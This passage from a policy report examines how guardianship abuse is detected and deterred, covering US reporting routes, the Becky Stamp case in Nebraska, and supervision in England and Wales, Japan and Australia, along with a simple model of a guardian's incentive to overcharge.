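Researchers can count only abuse that somebody has noticed and recorded. A ward may be unable to complain, and the person who would normally complain on her behalf is her guardian. Court staff told Teaster and colleagues that they learn of possible abuse in four ways: guardians' own reports and accountings, complaints, adult protective services and court visitors. Relatives, hospital staff, banks and journalists sometimes notice abuse that none of these revealed.

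### Reports and accountings

Courts mainly learn about abuse from guardians' own filings, so a dishonest guardian writes most of the evidence about himself. Every state requires accountings, and all except California also require reports on how the ward is doing.

A guardian's reports can still reveal signs of abuse. One court official told Teaster and colleagues that if a guardian has mostly copied last year's report, the court sends a monitor or calls the guardian in. In two states, software flags warning signs such as gifts, spending that exceeds income, or a house that appears in other databases but not in the inventory.

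Someone still has to follow up on guardians' reports, and some courts leave this to a judge's secretary or to clerks with "very little training". Some guardians file nothing. A missing report is a warning sign, because a guardian who is stealing may not want to account for the money, but an honest relative serving as guardian may also fail to file because the forms are too difficult.

### Complaints

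Most states have no formal process for complaints about guardians. In one state that does, anyone can file a form, and a local judge then decides whether to act, hold a hearing or do nothing. The court must also tell the guardian about the complaint. This is fair to a guardian who has done nothing wrong, but it could frighten a ward who depends on him for her home and her spending money. Teaster and colleagues list fear of retaliation among the reasons victims stay silent, along with isolation, shame and not recognizing the behaviour as abuse.

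Florida publishes unusually detailed figures. The state regulator takes complaints about professional guardians by phone, email, letter or referral. It first decides whether a complaint is "legally sufficient", meaning that the allegations, if true, would show a violation of professional standards. Investigators then try to establish whether they are true. The counts in the table come from OPPAGA.

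| Year | Complaints received | Legally sufficient | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 112 | 109 | 97% |
| 2020 | 124 | 69 | 56% |
| 2021 | 208 | 95 | 46% |
| 2022 | 79 | 54 | 68% |
| 2023 | 115 | 92 | 80% |
| 2024 (estimated) | 136 | 83 | 61% |
| Total | 774 | 502 | 65% |

The 83 sufficient complaints in 2024 equal 1.3 for every 100 active cases in Florida's database, or 15 for every 100 registered guardians. Neither figure is a rate of abuse, because several people may complain about the same guardian and a single complaint may concern many wards. The alleged violation can be anything from a missed visit to theft, and investigators may find that it never happened. The figures also exclude family guardians, who serve most wards, and any violations that nobody reported.

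Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Complaints rose by two-thirds in 2021, but a smaller share were legally sufficient. Perhaps publicity encouraged people with weaker complaints to come forward, or the office became stricter, and guardians' behavior may not have changed.

### Adult protective services and court visitors

Adult protective services agencies investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, whoever the suspect is. In some states, they don't reliably tell the court about allegations against a guardian. A judge could then approve a guardian's yearly report without knowing that the guardian is under investigation.

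Courts don't always pass on what they know either. In a 2014 survey of state courts that Teaster and colleagues describe, two-thirds of respondents said their court had acted against at least one guardian for misconduct or a serious failure of duty in the past three years. Courts had reported 39 percent of these cases to adult protective services, and 7 percent had led to a criminal conviction. Some of the misconduct was probably not criminal, so the low conviction rate doesn't show that guardians got away with crimes.

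A court visitor is someone the court sends to check on the ward. A visitor can see things that an accounting leaves out, such as the hunger and taped-up shoes that the judge mentioned at April Parks's sentencing. A visit reveals less if the guardian stays in the room, but the main problem is that most states have no visitor program.

### Relatives, hospitals, banks and journalists

Relatives are often the first to notice that something is wrong, unless the guardian keeps them away or is also a relative. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted Linda Laird, who had been her grandmother's co-guardian and co-conservator. She and her father took more than $21,000 in Social Security benefits and over $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026).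 Laird spent the money on jewelry, designer shoes and football tickets while her grandmother lived in a nursing home.

Investigators from the Social Security Administration worked on the case. When a ward receives federal benefits, an outside agency has a reason to check where the money went, but there may be no such agency for a ward who lives only on her savings.

Banks see every withdrawal, but a guardian has legal authority over the account, so a theft can look like an ordinary payment. CBS News' *Baltimore woman pleads guilty to stealing $70,000* concerns a 91-year-old whose goddaughter had a power of attorney. A neighbour first noticed the problem, and people in the community helped the victim report it to her bank. A ward would find this harder because the bank normally takes its instructions from her guardian. Bank records are more useful when someone else can check them, as in one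 local court program that gets information directly from financial institutions and compares it with the conservator's filings.

Hospital staff may see patients without the guardian present. The psychiatrist who examined Steven Stryker reported that he wanted to live, but the hospital deferred to his guardian, Rebecca Fierle. Hospitals may also be reluctant to complain about guardians who help them discharge patients.

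Journalists can put many families' stories together, as they did with Parks. But Teaster and colleagues found that media exposés tend to focus on sensational family disputes. A ward who has no family and pays a little too much each month is unlikely to make the news.

### How 1,000 incidents become 60

Suppose guardians commit 1,000 acts of abuse in a year. People report 200 of them (20 percent), the agency accepts 120 of those reports for investigation (60 percent), and investigators confirm 60 (half). The official record then contains 6 percent of the abuse.

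These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how abuse stays hidden mainly because nobody reports it. In this example, 800 acts go unreported, and 880 would remain hidden even if investigators confirmed every case they accepted.

Florida's 65 percent corresponds roughly to the second step, but nobody knows how much abuse by guardians goes unreported. An older Justice Department report estimated that people report only 1 case of elder abuse in 24. If that applied here, the 1,000 acts would produce about 42 reports and a dozen confirmed cases.

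The chain also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose 40 percent of abuse is reported in a group of wards who can use a phone, but only 5 percent in a group who cannot speak. If each group suffers 1,000 acts of abuse and everything else stays the same, the record will contain 120 cases from the first group and 15 from the second. Someone relying on the record would wrongly conclude that the wards who cannot speak are eight times safer.

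### Asking people directly

A confidential survey avoids all three steps, because researchers ask people what happened to them. Teaster and colleagues cite two sets of results based on what older people themselves reported:

| Type of abuse | Living in the community | Living in institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological | 11.6% | 33.4% |
| Financial | 6.8% | 13.8% |
| Neglect | 4.2% | 11.6% |
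| Physical | 2.6% | 14.1% |
| Sexual | 0.9% | 1.9% |

These rates are far higher than one would guess from official complaints. They don't prove that institutions cause more abuse, since residents are usually frailer and the two columns come from different studies. Nobody has verified the individual answers. But people with advanced dementia usually can't answer surveys, so these miss some of the people least able to protect themselves.

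Surveys would be especially useful for children in care. An official report of abuse in a foster home usually starts when a child tells an adult or an adult notices. But adults may stay silent, as the staff at Child C's facility in Texas did. A child who reports her foster father may have to move again and lose her school and friends, so she might sensibly keep quiet.

Many children in care are there because somebody abused them, so researchers who survey them have to word their questions to separate abuse at home from abuse in care. They also have to decide how much confidentiality to promise. Children will probably answer more honestly if they are anonymous, but then nobody can help a child who says she is in danger.

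People who have left care can speak without risking their placement. But their accounts often come late, when the staff may have moved on and it may be too late to prosecute. Bill Mesloh and Barbara Ann Neely told a court what Parks had done to them, but only after she no longer controlled their lives. Few wards get that chance, because most guardianships last until the ward dies.

### Becky Stamp kept her wards after her arrest

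Finding abuse doesn't necessarily stop it. In early November 2025 a Nebraska judge signed an arrest warrant for Becky Stamp, a private guardian who served wards in 18 counties. She had allegedly charged more than $21,000 at local shops to the account of a man who could not manage his own money. More than a month later she was still guardian to at least 25 people, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Woman charged with theft remained the court-appointed guardian for dozens*. She also controlled the money of most of them.

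One ward's lawyer alleged that Stamp kept taking money after her arrest. According to a court filing, she cashed an $810 check from a 46-year-old man's account on December 5, nearly a month after the arrest, and kept $400. A judge had appointed her his guardian that October after waiving the required credit and criminal history checks.

Several judges had already seen signs of trouble:

- In October 2024 a judge removed Stamp from one case after the ward's mother wrote that Stamp had had "almost zero communication" with her son.
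- In July 2025 judges in three counties ended her authority within two days because of missing financial reports or missed hearings about them.
- A judge who audited another case ordered her to repay $473 that she had overpaid herself, but left her in place.
- A 22-year-old ward wrote to a judge that Stamp didn't check up on her or help her, and asked for a new guardian. Stamp stayed.

Yet courts gave Stamp at least 14 new cases in 2025. Each judge was responsible for separate wards, and Nebraska law never requires a court to remove a guardian, even after criminal charges. Some judges suspended her quickly when they heard about the arrest, while others ordered reviews of her accounts.

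The argument for caution is reasonable, because Stamp had not been convicted and a ward without a guardian may have nobody who can consent to treatment or pay the rent. But a judge could suspend a guardian's control over money and leave her other powers in place until a replacement arrives, which would have made the December check much harder to cash.

Replacement guardians were hard to find. Jaclyn Daake, a lawyer for one of Stamp's wards, wrote to 11 people and needed three months to find someone, according to Flatwater Free Press' *No capacity*. Nebraska's Office of Public Guardian is supposed to be the last resort, but in the year to October 2025 it initially accepted only 2 of 124 nominations, plus another 32 people from its waitlist. Nearly five months after her arrest, Stamp still had six wards, and in three of those cases the office had declined to take over because it was full.

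On October 1, 2026, a court convicted Stamp after she pleaded no contest to one count of felony theft and 22 counts of financial exploitation, according to *Former guardian convicted after stealing $140,000 from 22 victims* (Adams, 2026). The $21,000 alleged at her arrest was about 15 percent of the $140,000 total. A judge who waited for proof of theft from a particular ward before acting could therefore have left another victim under her control.

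Every quarter, Nebraska's courts now review all the cases of any guardian with five or more wards and report warning signs to the judges. In 2026 the legislature voted 49–0 to limit private guardians to 20 cases and require them to visit each ward at least every three months. The limit should make it easier to replace a guardian when necessary, because fewer people would need a new one at once. But it may leave more wards waiting for the public guardian's office, whose budget the legislature did not increase.

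### Which routes need the ward to speak?

A ward's own complaint can expose abuse only if she is able to make it and someone takes it seriously. In Stamp's cases, a mother's letter worked and a ward's letter did not. Two letters to different judges are weak evidence, but a judge may well trust a ward less than her mother.

Surveys also depend on the ward's answers, but she can answer one without having the courage to start a case. A relative, nurse or neighbour can report abuse without her help, as can adult protective services once someone alerts them, but all of them often rely on what she tells them. The mother in Nebraska could complain about a lack of contact because she knew how rarely Stamp had been in touch.

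Accountings, bank records and lists of overdue reports can expose abuse without the ward having to report it. Missing paperwork was enough to end Stamp's authority in three counties. But these checks work best against theft, and a court can learn little from them about whether the ward is lonely or wants to live somewhere else. Stryker's do-not-resuscitate order, for example, would not have appeared in his bank records.

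Visits are the most promising way to cover both kinds of harm. An independent visitor can ask a ward what she wants, or check her room and her health if she cannot answer. Teaster and colleagues recommend testing a version of the Court Appointed Special Advocate (CASA) program for adults under guardianship. The evidence that CASAs improve outcomes for children is weak, but a visitor who only has to notice neglect and tell the judge has an easier job than one who has to recommend where a child should live.

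## Do England, Japan and Australia supervise guardians better?

Most US states have no program for visiting wards on a court's behalf. England and Wales have one, though it reaches only some wards each year. Japan's courts can prevent a guardian from accessing a ward's savings. Officials in both places also know roughly how many people their systems cover, which US officials don't. These are advantages, but the published figures don't show that wards suffer less abuse there. Australia is harder to judge because each state and territory has its own system.

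| | England and Wales | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | Court of Protection | Family court |
| Who supervises | Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency | Family court, sometimes with a paid supervisor |
| Who sets fees | Court rules, or court officials who assess the bill | A judge, case by case |
| Protection against theft | Security bond | Trusts and deposits that need a court's permission to unlock |
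| Checks on the ward | Visitors and yearly reports | Mainly yearly reports |
| How it ends | Death, recovery or a court order | Death or recovery, until a new law takes effect |
| Yearly figures | Caseload, visits, investigations | Caseload, recorded misconduct, losses |

### Deputies in England and Wales

The Court of Protection can appoint a deputy, the equivalent of a guardian or conservator, for someone who has lost mental capacity and has not given anyone a power of attorney. The deputy may be a relative, a professional such as a solicitor, or a local authority. There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). (The same report also gives a supervision caseload of 66,486, so even this count isn't exact.)

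US courts usually check the guardians they appoint. In England and Wales, a separate agency, the Office of the Public Guardian, does most of this work. Deputies send it a report every year, and its *Deputy annual report forms* include an extra form on fees for paid deputies. In 2025–26, the reports arrived on average 31 working days after the reporting period ended. The agency then took 22 working days to review them, against a target of 15.

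Relatives who serve as deputies can't charge for their time, but professionals can, either at fixed rates or by having court officials assess their bills. The ward also pays the agency an initial fee and an annual fee for supervision.

The court usually requires a deputy who manages money to take out a security bond, in an amount set for each case. If the deputy steals, the court can call in the bond. The insurer then pays the ward up to the bond's limit and can pursue the deputy to recover the money. This protects the ward better than a restitution order like the one against April Parks, under which victims recover only what the defendant can pay. But a bond pays out only after someone discovers the theft, and the premium comes out of the ward's own money.

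The agency commissioned 10,647 visits in 2025–26, 14 percent fewer than the year before. These visits could have reached at most about one in six wards, since some were to people who had granted powers of attorney, or to the deputies and attorneys themselves.

Concerns may come from a visitor, a yearly report, a relative or a care home. People raised 13,183 concerns about deputies and attorneys in 2025–26, and the agency accepted 3,645 for investigation. It assessed the risk within two days in 97 percent of cases, but investigations took 198 working days on average, or about nine months. The target was 70 days, and the previous year's average was 138. The agency's oversight ends when the person dies, so an investigation this slow may come too late for someone who is very old or ill.

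Thirteen percent of the 2,982 investigations that closed that year led to action in the Court of Protection. In 82 percent, the Office of the Public Guardian took no further action because the investigation had resolved the problem or found no evidence of one. The agency describes a person whose care home threatened eviction over unpaid fees. The attorneys had not stolen anything but were overwhelmed by the choice between selling the person's house and postponing the payment. They settled on a deferred payment after the agency and the local authority helped. The 82 percent therefore includes some useful work, but the figure doesn't show how much.

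In Nebraska, judges looked at Becky Stamp's cases one by one, whereas the agency in England can bring a group of cases against the same deputy or attorney. It used to file them all at once, but now usually files a few test cases and waits for the court to hear them before filing the rest. This avoids wasted work if the evidence is weak, but could leave other wards under a dishonest deputy in the meantime.

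If the court removes a deputy and nobody else is suitable to take over, it can appoint a professional from a panel. The agency expanded this panel from 52 to 127 members in January 2026. A similar list would have helped the Nebraska lawyer who had to write to 11 people to find one replacement.

### Attorneys whom nobody routinely checks

Supervision is much lighter when people choose their decision-maker in advance. Someone with capacity can sign a lasting power of attorney, which names an "attorney", usually a relative, to act for her if she loses capacity. The agency registers the document, but attorneys don't normally file yearly reports or take out a bond, and the agency looks at what they do only if someone raises a concern.

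The register held 3 million powers of attorney in 2017–18, and there were nearly 60,000 deputyship orders, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2017 to 2018*. Powers of attorney had more than tripled to 10.6 million by 2026, including an older type, while deputyships have barely grown. Many of the powers aren't in use yet because the people who signed them still have capacity, and one person can sign two.

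A good argument for the lighter rules is that a woman who picks her daughter knows more about her than a court does, and can cancel the power while she still has capacity. But once she loses capacity, she can't check her daughter's work any better than a ward could check a guardian's. In one recent case, a local authority reported attorneys for neglecting someone and making large gifts from that person's money. The attorneys refused or failed to provide accounts, so investigators went to the banks and found that the person was in debt. The neglect had also led to serious injuries. The court revoked the powers and appointed a panel deputy.

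A yearly report might have exposed the gifts sooner. But it would burden a huge number of honest families, and the agency is already late in reviewing about 64,000 deputyships. Its main investigation figures combine attorneys with deputies, so they can't show whether supervision makes deputies behave better than attorneys.

### Japan's recorded thefts

Japan's family courts appoint and supervise guardians. At the end of 2025 the adult guardianship system covered 259,901 people, according to the health ministry's overview, *成年後見制度の現状* (2026). About 70 percent were under full guardianship, in which the guardian controls all of the ward's property and can cancel any contract the ward makes, except for everyday purchases. Most of the others had a curator or an assistant, who has narrower powers.

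Most guardians in Japan used to be relatives, but only 16 percent of those appointed in 2025 were. Judicial scriveners, who handle legal paperwork such as property registration, were the largest group, followed by lawyers and social workers.

A judge reviews the guardian's work when deciding how much to pay the guardian from the ward's property. Courts received 208,639 requests for payment in 2025. This is safer than letting guardians pay themselves first and explain later. The current law doesn't specifically tell judges to consider what the guardian did, so a guardian has less reason to invent work, as Parks did, but also less reason to visit the ward. A new law will explicitly make the work a factor, which could give guardians more reason to do both.

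Japanese courts can also appoint a supervisor to watch the guardian, for example if the estate is large or the guardian has a conflict of interest. They did so 2,108 times in 2025. The ward pays for the supervisor too. Japan has no equivalent of England's routine bonds, though the government has asked professional bodies to work on insurance and other ways to compensate victims.

Japan's Supreme Court collects reports of misconduct from the family courts every year. The table combines the health ministry's totals with figures on professionals from the Supreme Court's *後見人等による不正事例*. The last column, from the Supreme Court's *後見制度支援信託等の利用状況等について* (2026), counts people whose savings courts had ever protected with a special trust or deposit.

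| Year | Misconduct cases | Losses (million yen) | Cases by professionals | People with protected savings so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 831 | 5,670 | 22 | 3,405 |
| 2015 | 521 | 2,970 | 37 | 10,008 |
| 2016 | 502 | 2,600 | 30 | 16,971 |
| 2017 | 294 | 1,440 | 11 | 21,523 |
| 2018 | 250 | 1,130 | 18 | 24,955 |
| 2019 | 201 | 1,120 | 32 | 28,078 |
| 2020 | 185 | 790 | 30 | 30,796 |
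| 2021 | 169 | 530 | 9 | 33,728 |
| 2022 | 191 | 750 | 20 | 36,549 |
| 2023 | 184 | 700 | 29 | 39,289 |
| 2024 | 188 | 790 | 27 | 42,125 |
| 2025 | 178 | 790 | 26 | 44,745 |

The misconduct figures also cover curators, assistants, guardians of children and supervisors. They count each case in the year the court finished dealing with it, which may be long after the theft. The last column counts a few people twice because they had both a trust and a deposit.

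Recorded cases fell by almost four-fifths from 2014 to 2025, but all of the decline was among non-professionals, mostly relatives. Their cases fell from 809 to 152, while cases involving professionals rose from 22 to 26. There are more professional guardians than before, so their rate of recorded theft may still have fallen. In 2025, professionals accounted for 15 percent of cases and about 20 percent of losses.

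### Can the trusts take the credit?

Japan introduced guardianship support trusts in February 2012. The guardian keeps enough money in an ordinary account to pay the ward's regular bills and puts the rest in a trust bank. The trust pays a fixed amount into the ordinary account at regular intervals. To withdraw more or cancel the trust, the guardian needs a written instruction from the family court. Support deposits work much the same way but use an ordinary bank.

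Suppose a ward has ¥30 million and spends ¥200,000 a month. Her guardian might keep ¥2 million and put ¥28 million in the trust. He could steal the ¥2 million, but he would have to deceive a judge to get the rest. An accounting, by contrast, would reveal a theft only after the money was gone.

The extra step doesn't seem to cause long delays. Courts issued 708 instructions for lump-sum withdrawals in 2025, more than four-fifths of them within a week. The most common reasons were living costs or school fees and the cost of moving into a care facility, with the guardian's own fee third.

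The trusts very probably prevented some large thefts. The average loss fell from about ¥6.8 million per case in 2014 to ¥4.4 million in 2025, which is consistent with guardians losing access to the biggest sums. But the trusts can hardly explain the whole decline, because the largest fall came in 2015, when courts recorded 310 fewer cases than in 2014. Only 3,405 people had ever had a trust by the end of 2014, and many of the thefts recorded in 2015 must have happened before then.

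Better detection may also partly explain the 2014 peak. That year, 2,033 of the 2,767 new trusts were for people who already had a guardian. A guardian who has to move a ward's savings into a trust has to show that the savings still exist. If this exposed a backlog of old thefts, recorded cases would have risen at first and then fallen, even if guardians had not become more honest. Nobody seems to have tested this.

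The Osaka Family Court's guardianship centre (2023) credits both the trusts and stricter supervision through yearly reports. The switch from relatives to professional guardians may have helped too. All three changes could reduce theft by relatives, and the national totals can't separate their effects. A better test would compare similar wards with and without trusts, or family courts that adopted trusts early with those that waited.

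Since 2019 the number of people who have ever had protected savings has risen by 59 percent, but misconduct has fallen only slightly. The trusts may still be working, because that number includes many early trusts that must have ended when the ward died. People with curators or assistants also couldn't use the trusts or support deposits until October 2025, when some banks opened the deposits to them. Only seven people in these two groups had used one by the end of the year.

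### Japan's plan to let guardianships end

Under Japan's current law, guardianship lasts until the ward dies or recovers, even if she needed a guardian for only one task. In 2025, 93 percent of applications, which could give several reasons, gave managing or closing bank accounts as a main reason, 36 percent mentioned dealing with real estate and 26 percent an inheritance. For example, a widow with dementia may need someone to agree to the division of her husband's estate. This might take six months, but the guardian would stay, and the widow would keep paying, for the rest of her life.

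The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a reform on June 17, 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System* (2026). The Japanese justice ministry's *成年後見制度に関する制度改正の状況について* (2026) describes the new rules, which must take effect by December 24, 2028:

- Assistance will replace guardianship and curatorship. The court will give the assistant power over particular matters, such as one inheritance, if the person needs help and consents.
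- The court can end the arrangement once the person no longer needs it, even if her capacity hasn't improved. It can do this without an application if the assistant's yearly report shows that the need has passed.
- The assistant has to find out what the person wants. The court can dismiss an assistant whenever the person's interests particularly require it, for example if the assistant never meets her.

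For people who lack capacity, a court can also choose a stronger version that lets the assistant cancel major transactions such as loans. The court normally needs the opinions of at least two doctors first.

This fixes the main flaw that kept Britney Spears under a conservatorship, because a court won't have to find that someone has recovered before releasing them. But roughly 239,000 people had guardians or curators at the end of 2025, and their arrangements will continue unless someone applies to end or replace them. A ward may not know that she can apply. The new ground for dismissal will apply to existing guardians, which may help some wards.

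In a presentation before the vote, *成年後見制度の改正について*, law professor Keisuke Shimizu (2026) noted doubts about whether people would be able to leave the system. A person who can't manage her bank account will still need someone to do it after the inheritance is settled, so a court may decide that the need never ends. A committee of the upper house called for more court staff and better support for people who leave the system. It also worried that abolishing guardians' broad power to cancel contracts would expose people to dishonest sellers, and asked the government to consider stronger consumer protection.

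### Australia's public trustees and publicity bans

Australia has eight guardianship systems, one for each state and mainland territory. A tribunal, less formal than a court, usually appoints a guardian for personal decisions and an administrator or financial manager for money. If no relative or friend is suitable, it can appoint a public guardian and a public trustee, both government bodies. Many orders have an end date or a review date. Supervision, visits and protection against theft vary from state to state.

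A public trustee is less likely than a private guardian to steal a ward's savings. But it can charge fees to people who can't switch to another provider, and families have long complained about the cost. In 2021 Queensland's Public Advocate, an official who speaks up for adults with impaired capacity, published a critical review of the state trustee's charges. A trustee that relies on fees has some of the same incentives as Mrs. Hale's guardian, even though no employee keeps the money.

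Several Australian states also made it an offence to publicly identify someone in a guardianship case without permission. These laws protected people's privacy but also stopped wards from telling their own stories. In Nevada, reports about the Norths helped to expose April Parks. Under an Australian publicity ban, the Norths and the journalists might have needed permission from a tribunal or court while Parks was still the Norths' guardian.

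Australia's Disability Royal Commission, a national inquiry into the abuse of disabled people, recommended in 2023 that publicity bans no longer be the default, though tribunals could still order secrecy in particular cases. It also called for more transparent trustee fees and much wider use of supported decision-making. Its recommendations didn't bind the states, which write their own guardianship laws.

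### What the figures can support

Japan had about 0.7 recorded misconduct cases for every 1,000 people in its system in 2025, compared with Florida's 13 legally sufficient complaints for every 1,000 professional guardianship cases in 2024. These rates measure different things, so the nearly 19-fold gap doesn't show how much safer Japanese wards are. Florida's figure counts unproven complaints, while Japan's counts only cases that a family court noticed and dealt with, and its courts may miss many more.

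England's figures can't settle the question either, because they include many concerns about attorneys, whom US guardianship statistics would normally leave out. Some of the recent rise in concerns may also come from an online form the agency launched in October 2025, which received more than 1,200 submissions by the end of March.

Even the number of guardianships is hard to compare. England and Wales have roughly 130 deputyships per 100,000 adults, compared with 664 active guardianships per 100,000 in the four US places that could count theirs in 2008. The gap partly reflects different laws. An English care home can hold a resident who lacks capacity under a separate procedure, without a deputy, so a low number of deputyships doesn't mean few people lose control of their lives.

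The data do support the narrower conclusion that officials in England and Japan can see more of what happens across their systems than US officials can. An English minister can find out that investigations are getting slower, and a Japanese judge can find out that theft by professionals hasn't declined. No US official could find out either for the whole country, although some states now have good records. Japan's trusts also go further than Nevada's new link to wards' bank accounts, because they block large withdrawals until a court approves them.

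Japan's misconduct figures are much less informative about neglect. A guardian who stole nothing but never met his ward might not appear in them.

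## Which conditions made capture possible?

Three features of guardianship initially seemed to be plausible causes of capture: wards cannot give effective feedback, courts do little checking, and guardians can profit from decisions against the ward's interests. The cases suggest that profit explains overcharging fairly well but hardly explains neglect. They also suggest that complaints and checks achieve little on their own, because people with power over a guardian often knew about the abuse and let it continue.

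### A simple model of temptation

Imagine a guardian who cares only about money and can gain G by overcharging a ward. If someone catches and punishes her, she loses L, which includes repaying the money, any fine and the fees she would have earned from future cases. If p is the chance of this happening, her average loss is p times L, and overcharging pays whenever

G > p × L

Suppose a guardian can overcharge her ward by $6,000 and would lose $50,000 if punished. Overcharging then pays if p, her chance of being punished, is below 12 percent. Say a ward who can complain has a 20 percent chance of getting her punished, and a careful audit has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, she escapes both 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9), so p is 28 percent. A ward who cannot complain has no chance of getting her punished, and a cursory audit has a 2 percent chance.

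| Ward | Audit | p | Average loss | Does overcharging pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can complain | Careful | 28% | $14,000 | No |
| Can complain | Thin | 21.6% | $10,800 | No |
| Silent | Careful | 10% | $5,000 | Yes |
| Silent | Thin | 2% | $1,000 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ward's silence and a thin audit both lower p, and how an audit good enough for a ward who can complain may be too weak for one who can't. To deter this guardian from overcharging a silent ward, the court would have to improve the audit further or raise L above $60,000.

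Penalties are sometimes far too small to deter overcharging. If a court only makes a guardian repay what she took, her loss if caught (L) equals her gain (G), and overcharging pays unless she is certain to be caught. The Nebraska judge came close to setting such a penalty by ordering Becky Stamp to repay $473 and leaving her in place as guardian.

The model omits at least three things, including neglect and sincere paternalism. A guardian with 80 wards may fail to visit them because she has no time, and a bigger fine won't give her more time. If Rebecca Fierle believed that her do-not-resuscitate orders were right, she had little reason to expect punishment for them.

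The model also leaves out loyalty among guardians, lawyers and judges who see each other in court every week. A lawyer may go easy on a colleague he will face again, even if nobody pays him to.

### Does capture require a profit?

Angelique Friend, a licensed fiduciary in Ventura County, California, often hired her husband, David Esquibias, as her lawyer. She also hired Townsgate In-Home Services to care for her clients. Esquibias founded that company in 2019, the year they married. In March 2026, CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband’s company* reported that the couple had received about $3 million from clients in six cases since 2019, including $2.7 million that went to Townsgate.

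One client, Grace Brown, had $1.1 million when the court appointed Friend. Friend paid Townsgate $873,000 of it over about three years. Another, Mary Jane Vind, paid Townsgate roughly $25,000 a month until Friend moved her to a nursing home that cost $7,500. Home care may still have been worth the money. The son of a third client was happy that his mother spent her last days in her own home, though he didn't know who owned Townsgate.

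Friend had a financial incentive, because every extra hour of care brought money into her household. She replied that she had disclosed the connection, obtained court approval and made sure the services were in her clients' best interests.

Relatives who serve as guardians often charge nothing, but some steal. Some of the officials Teaster and colleagues interviewed linked relatives to most of the potential fraud cases their states had investigated. Relatives also far outnumber professionals, so their larger share of investigations doesn't show that they are more dangerous. In Florida, professionals handle about one in six guardianship cases. If relatives handled all the others and accounted for 60 of every 100 fraud investigations, a professional's case would still be more than three times as likely to be investigated as a relative's.

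Family guardians show that theft can happen without fees. Access to the ward's money is enough, and a relative may also feel entitled to it as a future heir.

Colorado's Office of Public Guardianship serves people with no money or relatives to provide a guardian, so it had much less to gain from its clients, but it still served some of them badly. In February 2024 the office had two guardians for 82 clients, according to Colorado Politics' *Ex-staffers say Colorado’s Office of Public Guardianship is in crisis* (2024). Both worked remotely, possibly four to six hours' drive away, and visiting clients wasn't part of their job. Denver Health, the hospital system that had sent the office the most clients, told a state hearing in 2022 that the office had effectively abandoned a patient who died there, and the hospital system stopped making referrals.

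More than two dozen of the first 80 clients of Colorado's guardianship office died within three years, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's troubled guardianship office pursues 'cultural reset'*. The deaths don't necessarily show bad guardianship, since most of the dead were elderly and medically fragile. Colorado Politics (2022) reported that 47 of the first 86 clients were homeless when they came to the office, and homeless people tend to die young even with a good guardian. The office told The Colorado Sun (2022) that medical conditions had caused the first 14 deaths, but it released too little information for outsiders to check.

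Colorado's failures look more like neglect than capture, because nobody seems to have profited from them. Removing the profit motive would probably have protected Grace Brown's savings, but it doesn't make anyone visit a ward.

### What happened when wards spoke

Wards' complaints often led to no action. CalMatters' *‘A false front’* (2026) reports that Vinyasi complained to California's bureau about Donna Bogdanovich in 2019. The bureau took no action at the time, and Vinyasi says he eventually became homeless.

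When a judge told Alvaro Guevara, a 74-year-old ward in New York, that she would appoint someone to assess his needs and hire aides, he replied, "I need somebody who is honest." She promised him someone honest and chose Yvonne Murphy, who hired her own company, Beacon Eldercare. ProPublica found that Beacon received roughly $180,000 of Guevara's $305,000.

Complaints sometimes lead to prosecution. In 2023 a client of Gregory Oveross, a fiduciary in the Los Angeles area, complained to the California bureau that licenses fiduciaries, as did the nephew of another client. An investigator soon passed the case to the state's Department of Justice. Prosecutors now accuse Oveross of stealing over $6 million from five clients, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. He kept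 a valid license for more than two years during the investigation, so even a successful complaint left his other clients exposed.

A complaint seems to need a recipient with both the power and a reason to act on it. Steven Stryker's doctors believed that he wanted to live but thought the decision was his guardian's. CalMatters' *State prosecutors say an LA fiduciary stole millions from seniors* explains that California's bureau says it depends on the courts to police fiduciaries, while the courts often depend on the bureau. A ward who complains to either one can therefore find that it expects the other to act.

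### What happened when the court knew

A cursory audit can leave a court unaware of how a client's money was spent. Prosecutors say that Oveross wrote himself 19 checks worth $670,000 from one client's accounts and left them out of his report to the court. California's accounting form has a column for the number of every check, so that a reviewer can spot a missing check from a gap in the sequence. Oveross left that column blank, and a judge approved the report anyway.

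The court in Ventura County knew much more, because Friend and Esquibias often disclosed their connections to Townsgate. Judge Roger Lund approved the payments for years. In January 2024 he wrote in a tentative ruling that Friend had paid Townsgate at least $583,000 of Grace Brown's money without prior approval. He wanted to discuss making Friend pay it back, but after the hearing he approved the charges. The county had stopped requiring transcripts in probate court, so people who weren't at the hearing can't tell why he changed his mind.

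Lund was not always fully informed. CalMatters found at least two instances in which Friend did not tell the court that her husband owned the company. She also declared that she was not an agent or employee of Townsgate, although she had signed a state licensing form agreeing to represent it during opening hours. Friend says any help she gave was informal and unpaid.

When a client's daughter had the conflict raised in court in 2022, Lund said that Townsgate charged at or slightly below the market rate and that this was enough for the court. But a fair hourly rate, which Mrs. Hale's aide also charged in the earlier example, doesn't show that a client needs all the hours billed.

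New York's courts made a similar mistake with Murphy. State law bars guardians from providing health care to their wards for profit unless the court finds that nobody else is available. In 2015 a court examiner warned that Murphy's two roles could create a conflict in the case of Martin Chorost, who had dementia. Justice Lee Mayersohn ordered a review of the care. The review found the care "appropriate and beneficial", but there is no record that Mayersohn made the finding the law required. By the time Chorost died, he had paid Beacon $417,697, more than half his savings.

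Gary Knobel, a judge in a neighbouring county, handled Murphy differently that year. He approved a payment of $20,656 to Beacon for a blind 19-year-old's care, but ordered Murphy to disclose her compensation from Beacon in any future request. The payments then stopped. The young woman may have needed less care, or Murphy may have expected Knobel to refuse the next bill.

This could explain why disclosure did so little in Ventura. Disclosure makes detection certain, but p also depends on punishment. A guardian who expects the judge to approve everything can disclose the conflict without risk and later cite the approval in her defence.

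### Courts and guardians who keep meeting

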